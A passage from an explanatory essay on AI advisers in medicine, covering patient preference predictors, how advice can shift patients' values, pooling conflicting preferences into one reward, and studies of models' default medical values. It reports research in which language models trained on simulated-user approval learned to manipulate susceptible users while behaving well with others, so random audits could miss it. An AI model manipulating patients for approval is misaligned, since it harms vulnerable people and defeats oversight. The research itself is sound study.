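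Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) had defended the personalised predictor against other critics a month earlier, in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They accept that nobody can be certain what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. She can't be asked, she may have left no record, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her mind. But the same uncertainty applies to a relative's guess. They conclude that researchers should compare the available methods on people who can still answer, and use whichever comes closest to their answers.

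Their argument suggests a reply to Marchegiani, because a patient who left no clear statement may still have left a good deal of evidence. The woman may have turned down sedatives after two operations, complained about a friend's long illness and left a well-paid job to have more time outdoors. None of this settles whether she would accept a ventilator, but it may make one answer more likely. A relative who knew her would draw on the same sort of evidence. Marchegiani could answer that the search tool should show the family all the evidence and let them weigh it.

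So the dispute depends partly on whether a model combines weak evidence better than a relative who has read the same material. The 68% figure gives some reason to think it might, since relatives have a great deal of evidence and often misjudge it. But Earp and colleagues had not yet finished and formally tested a prototype, so they have no result that would settle this. In the interview study, language models predicted 69% of people's answers. Both papers cite the study as if the models had predicted about 85%, which is the models' 69% divided by the participants' 81%.

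Marchegiani's other objection is that the decision should rest on the patient's own values, and a guess from population patterns doesn't, even when it happens to be right. This seems too strict when the only alternative is a surrogate who has no idea what the patient wanted. A statistical guess may still help then, provided the tool labels it as a guess and doesn't imitate the patient's voice.

Funer and Hempeler add that a woman who signs an advance directive refusing ventilation is exercising her right to decide as well as supplying evidence of what she would like, whereas a prediction can only supply evidence. They would prefer that developers use AI to help people make such choices while they still can. People may still change their minds later, and many directives are too vague to apply, but this approach gives patients a say, including over whether anyone should use a predictor. *Should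 Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a prediction to play a part in decisions about them if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. Asking each person in advance would respect the wishes of both groups.

### When advice changes what the patient wants

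If a patient can still talk, the AI can also make its advice match her values better by changing those values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why ordinary training overlooks this. The standard Markov decision process has one fixed reward. In their version, the person's preferences are part of the situation, and the system's actions can change them. The same outcome can then score differently depending on whether the developer uses her preferences from before the change, those from after it, or some other set.

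Take two women who both start with a weight of 0.5 for life with A's side effects, so that B, at 2.25 QALYs, is better for them than A, at 2.0. The AI tells the first woman only about patients who are happy on A, and her weight rises to 0.8. The second woman's 0.5 rests on the mistaken belief discussed earlier, that A would confine her to bed. The AI corrects it, and her weight rises to 0.7. Both now choose A. Suppose that with full information and time to think, the first woman would have gone back to 0.5 and the second would have stayed at 0.7. The table shows what A is worth on each standard, compared with 2.25 for B:

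| What the AI did | Earlier weight | Later weight | Reflective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told her only the happy stories | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Corrected a false belief | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Scoring by later preferences rewards both conversations, and it rewards the one that misled the patient more. It is also the easiest standard to use, since a developer only has to ask people afterward whether they are happy with their choice. As with GPT-4o and its thumbs-up ratings, training would strengthen whatever ways of talking leave people most satisfied, even if the AI did not intend to manipulate anyone.

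*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports something like this. The researchers trained language models on approval from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-style conversations, and the models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation. The experiment can't show how often real patients would be manipulated this way, but seriously ill people who want reassurance are a plausible target.

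Scoring by earlier preferences removes the incentive, because the first woman's original weight still favours B. But it also penalises the AI for correcting the second woman's mistake. An adviser trained on this standard would score best by leaving false beliefs uncorrected whenever correcting them might lead a patient to choose a treatment she had first ranked lower. Patients who began with no settled view would be held to their first answers, even if those answers depended more on the wording of the question than on anything they cared about.

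The reflective standard gives the right result for both women, but nobody can observe the preference it uses. A developer would have to estimate what each patient would want after thinking it over, and someone has to decide what counts as thinking it over. One patient would pray about it, another would talk to her daughters, and another would read the trial results. If the AI supplies both the information and the questions a patient reflects on, it can influence her conclusion too.

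Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring a system when people's preferences can change. Each either left room for influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious to be useful. For example, a developer could reward only advice that a patient's earlier and later weights both support. The AI would then get no reward for its happy stories, but it would also get none for telling the second woman that she wouldn't be confined to bed.

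According to Carroll and colleagues, scoring each answer immediately helps to some extent, because the AI then can't raise its score by influencing a patient over several weeks. It doesn't help when a single answer is enough to sway the patient, as happened with the lung cancer figures.

Developers can measure this influence even if they can't agree on which preferences should count. They could randomly assign patients either to read a plain description of A and B or to talk to the AI, then test what both groups know and ask for their weights. Suppose both groups understand the treatments equally well, but those who talked to the AI give life on A an average weight of 0.65 and the others give it 0.55. The AI is then changing how people value life on A as well as what they know about it. The average patient who talked to the AI would be better off with A, while the average patient who read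 the description would be better off with B. Developers would have to find out what in the conversations caused the difference before using the patients' approval as a reward.

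## Can conflicting values be combined in one reward?

Even if developers knew every patient's values exactly, they would still be training one model for people who disagree. Suppose five patients face the choice between A and B. Two don't much mind A's side effects and give life on A a weight of 0.9. The other three find that life hard to bear and give it 0.4. B is worth 2.25 QALYs to each patient.

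| Patients | QALYs from A | QALYs from B | Better for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with a weight of 0.9, each | 3.6 | 2.25 | A |
| Three with a weight of 0.4, each | 1.6 | 2.25 | B |
| All five together | 12.0 | 11.25 | |

Giving everyone A yields more total QALYs than giving everyone B, because the two patients who prefer A gain 1.35 each while the three who prefer B lose only 0.65 each. The majority, however, prefers B. Giving each patient the treatment she prefers yields 2 × 3.6 + 3 × 2.25 = 13.95 QALYs, more than giving everyone the same treatment.

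### What a pooled reward model learns

Now suppose the same five patients each choose between an answer recommending A and an equally well-written one recommending B. B wins 60% of the comparisons. As in the earlier example of 100 raters, the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, scores the answer recommending B higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A model that maximizes this reward recommends B to everyone, for a total of 11.25 QALYs. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so it might still recommend A sometimes, but it couldn't direct those recommendations to the patients who want A.

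Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. Here the hidden context is how much each patient minds the side effects. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

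Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This gives the same result as a majority vote when there are only A and B to compare, but may give a different one when there is a third option.

Suppose the developer adds answers recommending a weaker version of A, which has the same side effects but gives only 3.5 years of life. All five patients prefer A to it. The two who want A still prefer the weaker version to B, and the other three still put B first. If the developer samples all pairs equally often, the Borda counts are:

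| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against weaker A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Weaker A | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

The reward model now ranks A first, although nobody has changed her preference between A and B and nobody would choose the weaker version over A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ranking can depend on which answers the developer samples, even with unlimited data. In this example, if A and B appear equally often, B stays ahead until the weaker version makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers.

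Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also exploit the rule. If two of the three patients who want B falsely said they preferred the weaker version to A, A's average would fall to 50% and B would rank first again.

### Strength of preference

A comparison records which treatment a patient prefers but not by how much. Suppose the two patients who want A gave it a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.9. Each would get 2.4 QALYs from A and would still choose it, so the developer would collect the same comparisons. But A's total would fall from 12.0 to 9.6, well below B's. No training method could therefore determine from these comparisons alone which treatment has the higher total.

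Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons alone can't always identify the option with the highest average utility, however many the developer collects. They also describe an exception: if the differences between people act like random noise that affects every option in the same way, the reward model ranks options correctly by average utility. The five patients don't fit this exception, because they disagree widely about A and agree about B.

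If people sometimes choose the option they value less, their inconsistency gives the developer some information about the strength of their preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula individually, so that she picks her favourite more reliably the more she prefers it. With the QALY differences here, each patient who wants A would choose it 79% of the time, and each patient who wants B would choose it 66% of the time. A would then win 52% of all comparisons, and the reward model would favour it, as the total does. If patients' choices were three times as sensitive to the differences, A would win only 47%, and the reward model would favour B again.

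Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion, which is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by that of the trained policy, in the worst case. In this example, giving everyone B instead of A produces a ratio of only 12.0 / 11.25 = 1.07. The distortion of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback can grow without limit, depending on how the developer samples the comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback has the best possible guarantee on distortion when each person supplies one comparison. It looks for an answer, or a mixture of answers, that no alternative beats on average. But if B wins 60% of the comparisons, a model trained this way also recommends B to everyone.

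### One scale for five people

Adding up QALYs across patients assumes that one patient's 0-to-1 scale means the same as another's. The time trade-off can't test this assumption, because each person compares only her own possible lives. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, make the scales comparable by stipulating that a given number of years in full health has the same value for everyone.

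Suppose instead that the two patients who want A are in their late eighties and feel their lives are complete, while the other three have young children. If a healthy year is worth 70% as much to the older patients, A's total becomes 9.84 and B's becomes 9.9. B now has the higher total, although no patient's preference has changed.

Nobody has a reliable way to measure that 70%. Supporters of QALYs can instead argue that it is fair to count everyone's healthy years equally, but the total of 12.0 then depends on a moral judgment as well as on the patients' answers.

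### What Harsanyi and Arrow proved

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities together. The theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, concerns an impartial observer who ranks outcomes for a whole group. It has three conditions:

- Each person ranks gambles by their expected utility.
- The observer also ranks gambles by expected utility.
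- If everyone in the group is indifferent between two prospects, so is the observer.

Harsanyi proved that the observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. If the observer also shares any preference that someone holds and nobody opposes, every weight can be positive.

The theorem does not prove that the weights are equal. With equal weights on the five patients' QALYs, the observer chooses A. If the observer gives each patient who wants A less than about 72% of the weight of each patient who wants B, the observer chooses B, which is equally consistent with the theorem. According to Harsanyi, whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much the observer knows about the individuals.

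Harsanyi had offered a separate argument for equal weights in 1953. Applying it here means choosing a treatment for all five patients as if you had an equal chance of being any of them. A gives an average of 2.4 QALYs and B gives every patient 2.25, so someone who cares only about the average would choose A. A more cautious person might choose B, because A carries a 60% chance of getting only 1.6.

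*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes another criticism of Harsanyi's sum, which the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection". It is that the numbers being added represent people's choices between gambles and may not measure how well their lives go. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) defend the sum against a similar criticism from the economist Amartya Sen. They start with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk and assume that it extends to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then yields a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This connects the sum to well-being, but someone still has to justify the weights.

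Kenneth Arrow's theorem is about rules that use only people's rankings. Such a rule takes any set of individual rankings and returns one consistent ranking for the group. Arrow proved that no rule can do this while also meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always determines the group's.

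The theorem applies only when there are at least two people and three options, as Electowiki's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* explains. It therefore doesn't rule out a fair vote between A and B alone, where a simple majority meets all three conditions. When the developer added the weaker version of A, the pooled reward model broke the second condition, because A overtook B without anyone reranking them. The theorem also doesn't imply that majority voting fails for every group. The five patients' majority votes still give a consistent order of B, A and weaker A. In other groups, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no consistent order.

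Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Sen replied that someone judging what is best for a society, rather than counting votes, may need such comparisons. Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems are consistent because Harsanyi's sum uses information that Arrow's rules exclude. A developer with only rankings faces Arrow's limits, while one with time trade-off answers can add them up, but only by assuming a common scale.

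### Other rules for the same five patients

Manski and Mullahy, who both advised on the new UK value set, propose judging a policy by a quantile of its outcomes instead of the average. The developer ranks the patients from the worst outcome to the best and compares policies by the outcome at a chosen position. The ranked outcomes with A are 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 3.6 and 3.6 QALYs, while everyone has 2.25 with B. B is better at every quantile up to 0.6, including the median (the 0.5 quantile), and A is better above 0.6.

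Finding a quantile only requires ranking the outcomes, so a few extreme values can't dominate it. This is useful for states worse than death, where the standard interview can't record very negative values and analysts rely on a statistical model to estimate them. But a quantile also ignores large benefits. If A gave the two patients who want it forty healthy years each, B would still have the better median. Someone also has to choose the quantile, and a lower one gives more weight to people who do badly.

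At the lowest quantile, the rule depends only on the worst-off person, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to language models. It sorts raters into groups by their comparisons, learns a separate reward for each group, and trains the model to raise the lowest of these rewards. In one test, most raters wanted film reviews to be positive and a minority wanted them to be short. A model trained on a single pooled reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short.

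Giving all five patients B protects the worst-off better than giving them all A, since the lowest outcome is 2.25 QALYs with B and 1.6 with A. But the lowest outcome is also 2.25 if each patient gets the treatment she prefers. A developer who looked only at the worst-off would see no difference between giving everyone B and following each patient's preference, even though two patients gain 1.35 QALYs each when preferences are followed and the others lose nothing.

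Shirali and colleagues identify a deeper problem with learning such a rule from comparisons. A patient's choices show the difference between her scores for two answers, but not where her scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both scores of one patient who wants A leaves her choices unchanged. Her scores become 0.6 for A and −0.75 for B, so she is the worst-off under either treatment, and the rule switches to A. The ranking by totals stays the same because both totals fall by 3. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid such reversals. The QALY scale avoids them by fixing death at 0 for everyone, but this again assumes a common scale.

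### Learning the range, or learning by group

A reward model can also record that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. If it worked perfectly on the five patients, it would give A a 60% chance of being worth 1.6 and a 40% chance of being worth 3.6, and score B at 2.25 for everyone.

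The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. One measure was the share of the variation in scores explained by the answers themselves rather than hidden context. In one version of the method, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which raters had judged what.

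The researchers then scored each answer by the low end of its range. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so for 25.1% of the prompts, and the best version that used the low end did so for 13.4%. This caution suits safety, where one serious objection may be reason enough to refuse, but it is less suitable for choosing between A and B. A model that always chose the option with the better low end would recommend B to everyone, only because patients disagree more about A. A wide range is more useful as a signal that the adviser should ask the patient about her values before recommending anything.

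The range doesn't show which patients want A, but information about groups might. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes training one model that takes a user's groups as input. The groups can overlap, and each person supplies only one comparison. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, the model's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mixture of answers.

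The benefit depends on choosing groups whose members agree. If the developer groups the five patients by whether they would rather live longer or feel better, everyone in each group wants the same treatment, and the model can reach the full 13.95 QALYs. Grouping them by sex or age would help much less if each group contained patients of both kinds. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) found that groups based on raters' values predicted their judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups. Asking patients about side effects is therefore likely to be more useful to an adviser than knowing their age.

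If nobody has recorded which group each rater belongs to, the developer has to infer the groups from the raters' comparisons. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) that choices between two answers are not enough for this and that raters need to compare three. The smallest possible group is one patient, and a reward can serve her directly by taking as an input how she weighs the conflicting values.

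### Tests of pluralism in health

Researchers have also tested whether models can express a variety of views about health. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, assembled 13,601 short descriptions of situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions from existing surveys, polls and collections of moral dilemmas. The tasks follow the three forms of pluralism:

- **Overton:** the model responds to a situation such as "Abstain from vaccination". Another model measures what percentage of the relevant values the response covers. For vaccination these are health, autonomy and the duty to protect others.
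- **Steerable:** the model answers from a stated point of view, and the score is its accuracy.
- **Distributional:** the score measures how closely the spread of the model's answers matches the spread of people's answers.

Shetty and colleagues tested eight models. Google's small Gemma-7B, when instructed to be pluralistic, had the highest coverage, at 40.61%. A more elaborate method, which combined messages from several models trained on different communities' views, usually gave a model lower coverage than it had on its own.

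Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, tried a method called EthosAgents. For each situation, a language model invents six characters, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective well-being and reasons as a utilitarian. Another model writes a comment from each character's point of view, and the main model combines the comments into one answer. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, instead pick six relevant values from a list and produce a comment for each by adjusting a model's internal activity. The table shows the percentage of values covered:

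| Main model | No help | Told to be pluralistic | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 25.4 | 30.7 |

EthosAgents raised coverage for five of the seven models but lowered it for Gemma-7B and ChatGPT. Zhong and colleagues did not compare it with a simple instruction to be pluralistic, which did better than EthosAgents on four of the seven. VISPA beat the simple instruction on all seven models and beat EthosAgents on five. The models are old and mostly small, so the scores give little idea of what current models can do.

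High coverage also doesn't show that an answer would help a patient. Shetty and colleagues found that longer answers tended to score higher, because each extra sentence is another chance to match a value. An answer about A and B could mention autonomy, family and duty without saying how long the patient would live on either treatment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a benchmark can measure coverage only against the viewpoints its builders collected.

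VITAL's questions also don't closely resemble treatment decisions. Its largest topics include vaccine mandates and dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. People who checked a tenth of the items judged only 80% of those to be about health, and one borderline item was "Spanking my children". Chandak and colleagues object that a benchmark of this kind sets health against religious or environmental concerns and doesn't necessarily reflect how physicians reason. Both VITAL and the EthosAgents study used only English. The human judges who compared EthosAgents with other methods included two of its authors, and agreement among the judges was modest.

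AIs with perfect scores can produce very different outcomes for patients. An AI that exactly matched the distribution of the five patients' views would randomly recommend A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. The patients' expected total would be 0.4 × 12.0 + 0.6 × 11.25 = 11.55 QALYs, less than the 12.0 they would get if everyone received A. An AI that perfectly followed each patient's stated values would reach 13.95 QALYs.

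### Private choices and shared resources

When each patient can have the treatment she wants, the AI does not need to recommend the same one to everyone. Recommending A to a patient who wants B loses her 0.65 QALYs and does nothing for the patients who want A. A gives the higher group total only if everyone must have the same treatment.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) proposes training models so that no change could help one group without hurting another. If the model must give all five patients the same answer, both A and B pass this test, so the test doesn't settle which to give. If the model can give different answers, individual advice is better than either, because it helps the three who want B compared with giving everyone A, helps the two who want A compared with giving everyone B, and hurts nobody in either case.

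An adviser with no information about a patient gets the highest average across the five by recommending A, which gives 2.4 QALYs. If it asks the patient and follows the answer, the average rises to 2.79. The difference of 0.39 QALYs is about 20 weeks of full health per patient, a large gain from one question, provided that the patient can answer it reliably.

A choice stops being private when it uses money that others need or affects other people's health, as vaccination does. Suppose a hospital can afford the equipment for only one of the two treatments. It must then choose one for all five patients, and the choice depends on the rule it uses. Treatment A has the higher total, but a majority of the patients favour B, which also has the better median and the better outcome for the worst-off patient. Manski and Mullahy cite the National Health Service as an important real case, because it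 decides what to fund by adding up benefits. They consider it indefensible to treat the sum as the only reasonable rule.

The rule a health service uses to decide which treatments it will pay for doesn't have to be the adviser's reward. The adviser can help each patient choose among the funded treatments by her own values. If the service won't pay for treatment A, the adviser should say so rather than tell a patient who wants A that treatment B suits her better.

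Allocating scarce organs requires a common rule even when patients have the same values. If two patients need the only available liver and both want to live, good advice to each is to accept it. Someone has to rank them by urgency, expected benefit, time on the waiting list or some combination of these. An adviser can explain that ranking and help a patient decide whether she wants a transplant at all. But if the adviser's reward also included the benefit to the other patient, it could get a higher reward by talking her out of the operation, and she could not tell whose interests the advice served.

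## Do current models follow the patient's values or their own?

A model that recommends a treatment to a patient who has said nothing about her values still has to weigh extra years of life against side effects. The trade-offs it makes in that case are its default values. In 2026, several groups of researchers measured these defaults and tested whether models change their advice when told what matters to the patient. The defaults differed widely between models. Most models shifted their advice toward the stated values, but some barely changed it.

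### Four principles and 50 dilemmas

Chandak and colleagues compared models with physicians using a test they call VALUEPRISM. It rests on principlism, a framework for medical ethics associated with Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which has four principles:

- **Autonomy:** respect the patient's own decisions.
- **Beneficence:** act in the patient's best interest.
- **Nonmaleficence:** avoid foreseeable harm to the patient.
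- **Justice:** treat people fairly and share limited care fairly among them.

By design, the framework doesn't rank its four principles. If a patient refuses treatment A because of its side effects but her doctor thinks the extra years would be good for her, autonomy and beneficence conflict. Two doctors who accept all four principles can then give her different advice.

Each of the 50 VALUEPRISM cases describes such a conflict and offers two medically reasonable recommendations. One case concerns a baby born at 25 weeks with severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. The parents want all life support to continue, but several clinicians worry that the procedures have become disproportionate. The two recommendations are to continue intensive care or to take the baby off the ventilator and give comfort care. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians then reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited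 24 of the remaining 50.

Every recommendation has a hidden label for each principle: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Suppose the first option promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, while the second promotes autonomy and is neutral on beneficence. Subtracting the second option's labels from the first's gives +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. The researchers multiply each difference by the weight a decision-maker gives that principle and add the results. If the sum is s, the probability of choosing the first option is 1 / (1 + e^−s), the same formula that reward models use.

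If a decision-maker gives beneficence a weight of 1.0 and autonomy a weight of 0.3, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of choosing the first option. If the weight on autonomy is 0.8 instead, the sum is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the chance falls to 35%. In the real test, the researchers know the choices but not the weights, so they look for the weights that best fit the choices in all 50 cases. They then convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

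### What the models and physicians chose

In January 2026 the researchers put each case to 12 models ten times. Between January and June, 25 American physicians each answered every case once. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes.

Each model, by contrast, nearly always gave the same answer when asked about the same case again. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 when all the answers to a case are the same and 1 when they split evenly. The median entropy across cases was 0 for 11 of the 12 models and 0.855 for the physicians, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. When the researchers retested ten of the models without requiring them to choose, about 99% of the answers still recommended one option.

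However, a model's entropy measures how much its own answers to the same case vary, while the physicians' entropy measures how much answers vary from one physician to another. Because each physician answered each case only once, the study can't show whether a physician would be any less consistent than a model.

The table gives the inferred shares for the physicians and some of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers added in July:

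| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
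| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

Chandak and colleagues tested whether each model's weights for the four principles, taken together, were further from the pooled panel's than those of 95% of individual physicians. Four of the original 12 models were (Sonar Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2), and they gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weight. The other eight fell within the physicians' range. But all 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled panel did, and six gave it less than the 16.7% given by the lowest individual physician.

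The shares also make the differences look bigger than they are in practice. To get them, the researchers divide each weight by 0.262 and raise e to the result, which magnifies small gaps. GPT-5.2's share for beneficence is 11 times its share for autonomy. But if one option promoted only beneficence and the other only autonomy, the formula implies that GPT-5.2 would have about a 65% chance of choosing the first, compared with 47% for the panel. GPT-5.2 therefore leans clearly toward overriding patients, but by much less than 11 to 1.

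GPT-5.6 Sol gave autonomy twice the share that GPT-5.2 did, bringing it just inside the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation also differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. A hospital that updates its model may therefore change the advice its patients get on contested decisions, even if it only wanted better diagnoses.

### How reliable the weights are

A model could be consistent because it reacts to certain phrases rather than their meaning. To check, the researchers reworded the value-laden parts of each case and gave the new versions to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fewer than 9% of decisions changed, compared with 3% when the researchers reran the same text. When they reversed the meaning, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, 23% changed.

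So the models do respond to values. They didn't necessarily ignore the patient the other 77% of the time, because the reversed phrases could concern any of the four principles, and the other facts in a case might still have favoured the original recommendation.

The labels are a weaker point. Eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, and pairs of physicians agreed on only 59% of labels on average. They mostly disagreed about whether a principle was involved at all. With the new labels, the top-ranked principle changed for 6 of the 12 models, and only 2 models kept the same order for all four principles. These changes probably understate the problem, because the researchers kept the original label wherever the new ones produced no majority, which happened for about 36% of labels.

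The models' distances from the panel were more stable. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro stayed furthest from it, and Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large stayed closest. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that GPT-5.2's choices differ from these physicians' choices, but much weaker on which principle carries the most weight in any given model's choices.

Being close to the panel isn't necessarily a virtue, either. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and they were not patients.

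*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) found much less variety among models. It tested 11 mostly older models on 208 dilemmas about rare diseases, and all 11 favoured justice, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was at stake. Many of those cases involved a committee dividing scarce resources, and fairness is a large part of a committee's job, so the result may reflect the cases more than the models.

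Zhao and colleagues also found that OpenAI's GPT models had 5.7 times the odds of choosing the option that favoured autonomy when an individual was making the decision than when a committee was. They call this an authority bias, but the two sets of cases also differed in other ways, and an adviser arguably should give more weight to a patient's wishes when the decision is hers.

### When the patient states a preference

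Doctors and ethicists have proposed labels that would disclose a medical AI's default values. To supply data for these labels, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested how models respond when patients say what they want. It used two cases drawn from the records of patients on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

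Each case appeared in 13 versions. One stated no preference, and the other 12 each added a sentence or two from the patient, covering both sides of six preferences. For example, one patient says that "quality of life matters more than length of life", and another wants to live as long as possible despite the side effects. The other preferences concerned risk, cost, the burden of treatment, natural remedies and how much say the patient wanted in the decision.

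Basu gave every version once to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). In versions with no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, and Claude and Gemini each averaged 2.0.

All four models reported acknowledging the patient's values every time she stated any. This is weak evidence that they took those values into account, because they were instructed to do so and the answer form asked them to tick a box saying whether they had. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, which is 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum, as the study's own index shows. The paper's text instead gives "3% to 7%", apparently because Basu divided by four twice.

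Even the corrected figures make the models look less responsive than they were. A third of the statements, such as wanting a simple treatment plan, gave no reason to expect a more or less aggressive recommendation. Without them, the range is about 17% to 30%. A model that starts at 2 also can't move four points in either direction. The table shows how far each model moved for the preference closest to the choice between A and B, and how much room it had:

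| Model | Starting score | Change when quality of life comes first | Room to go down | Change when length of life comes first | Room to go up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

When the patient put quality of life first, DeepSeek-R1 moved to the most conservative score, while Gemini's score didn't change. But Gemini's score had started low, so its advice may already have suited her.

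The models also rated their own recommendations, and nobody checked those ratings against a clinician's. A model could recommend a different drug and still rate it 3, or keep the same drug and lower the rating. The study can't reliably rank the four models because it used only two cases and ran each version once. It does show that a patient can learn very little from a statement such as "I have taken your preferences into account." Chandak and colleagues similarly found that their models' written explanations covered about 86% of the principles at stake on the two sides, but the models then made the same choice almost every time.

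Basu also tested six changes to the instructions, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case. The average movement rose from 17% to 23% of the scale when the model scored each treatment on several criteria or first stated its own default values. It fell to 15% when the model listed the patient's values before answering. None of these differences was statistically significant.

### Inferring a model's values from its choices

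Researchers can infer a model's values from its decisions instead of asking it to rate itself. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for four diagnoses: structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children, and colic in babies. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the same patient or defer the decision.

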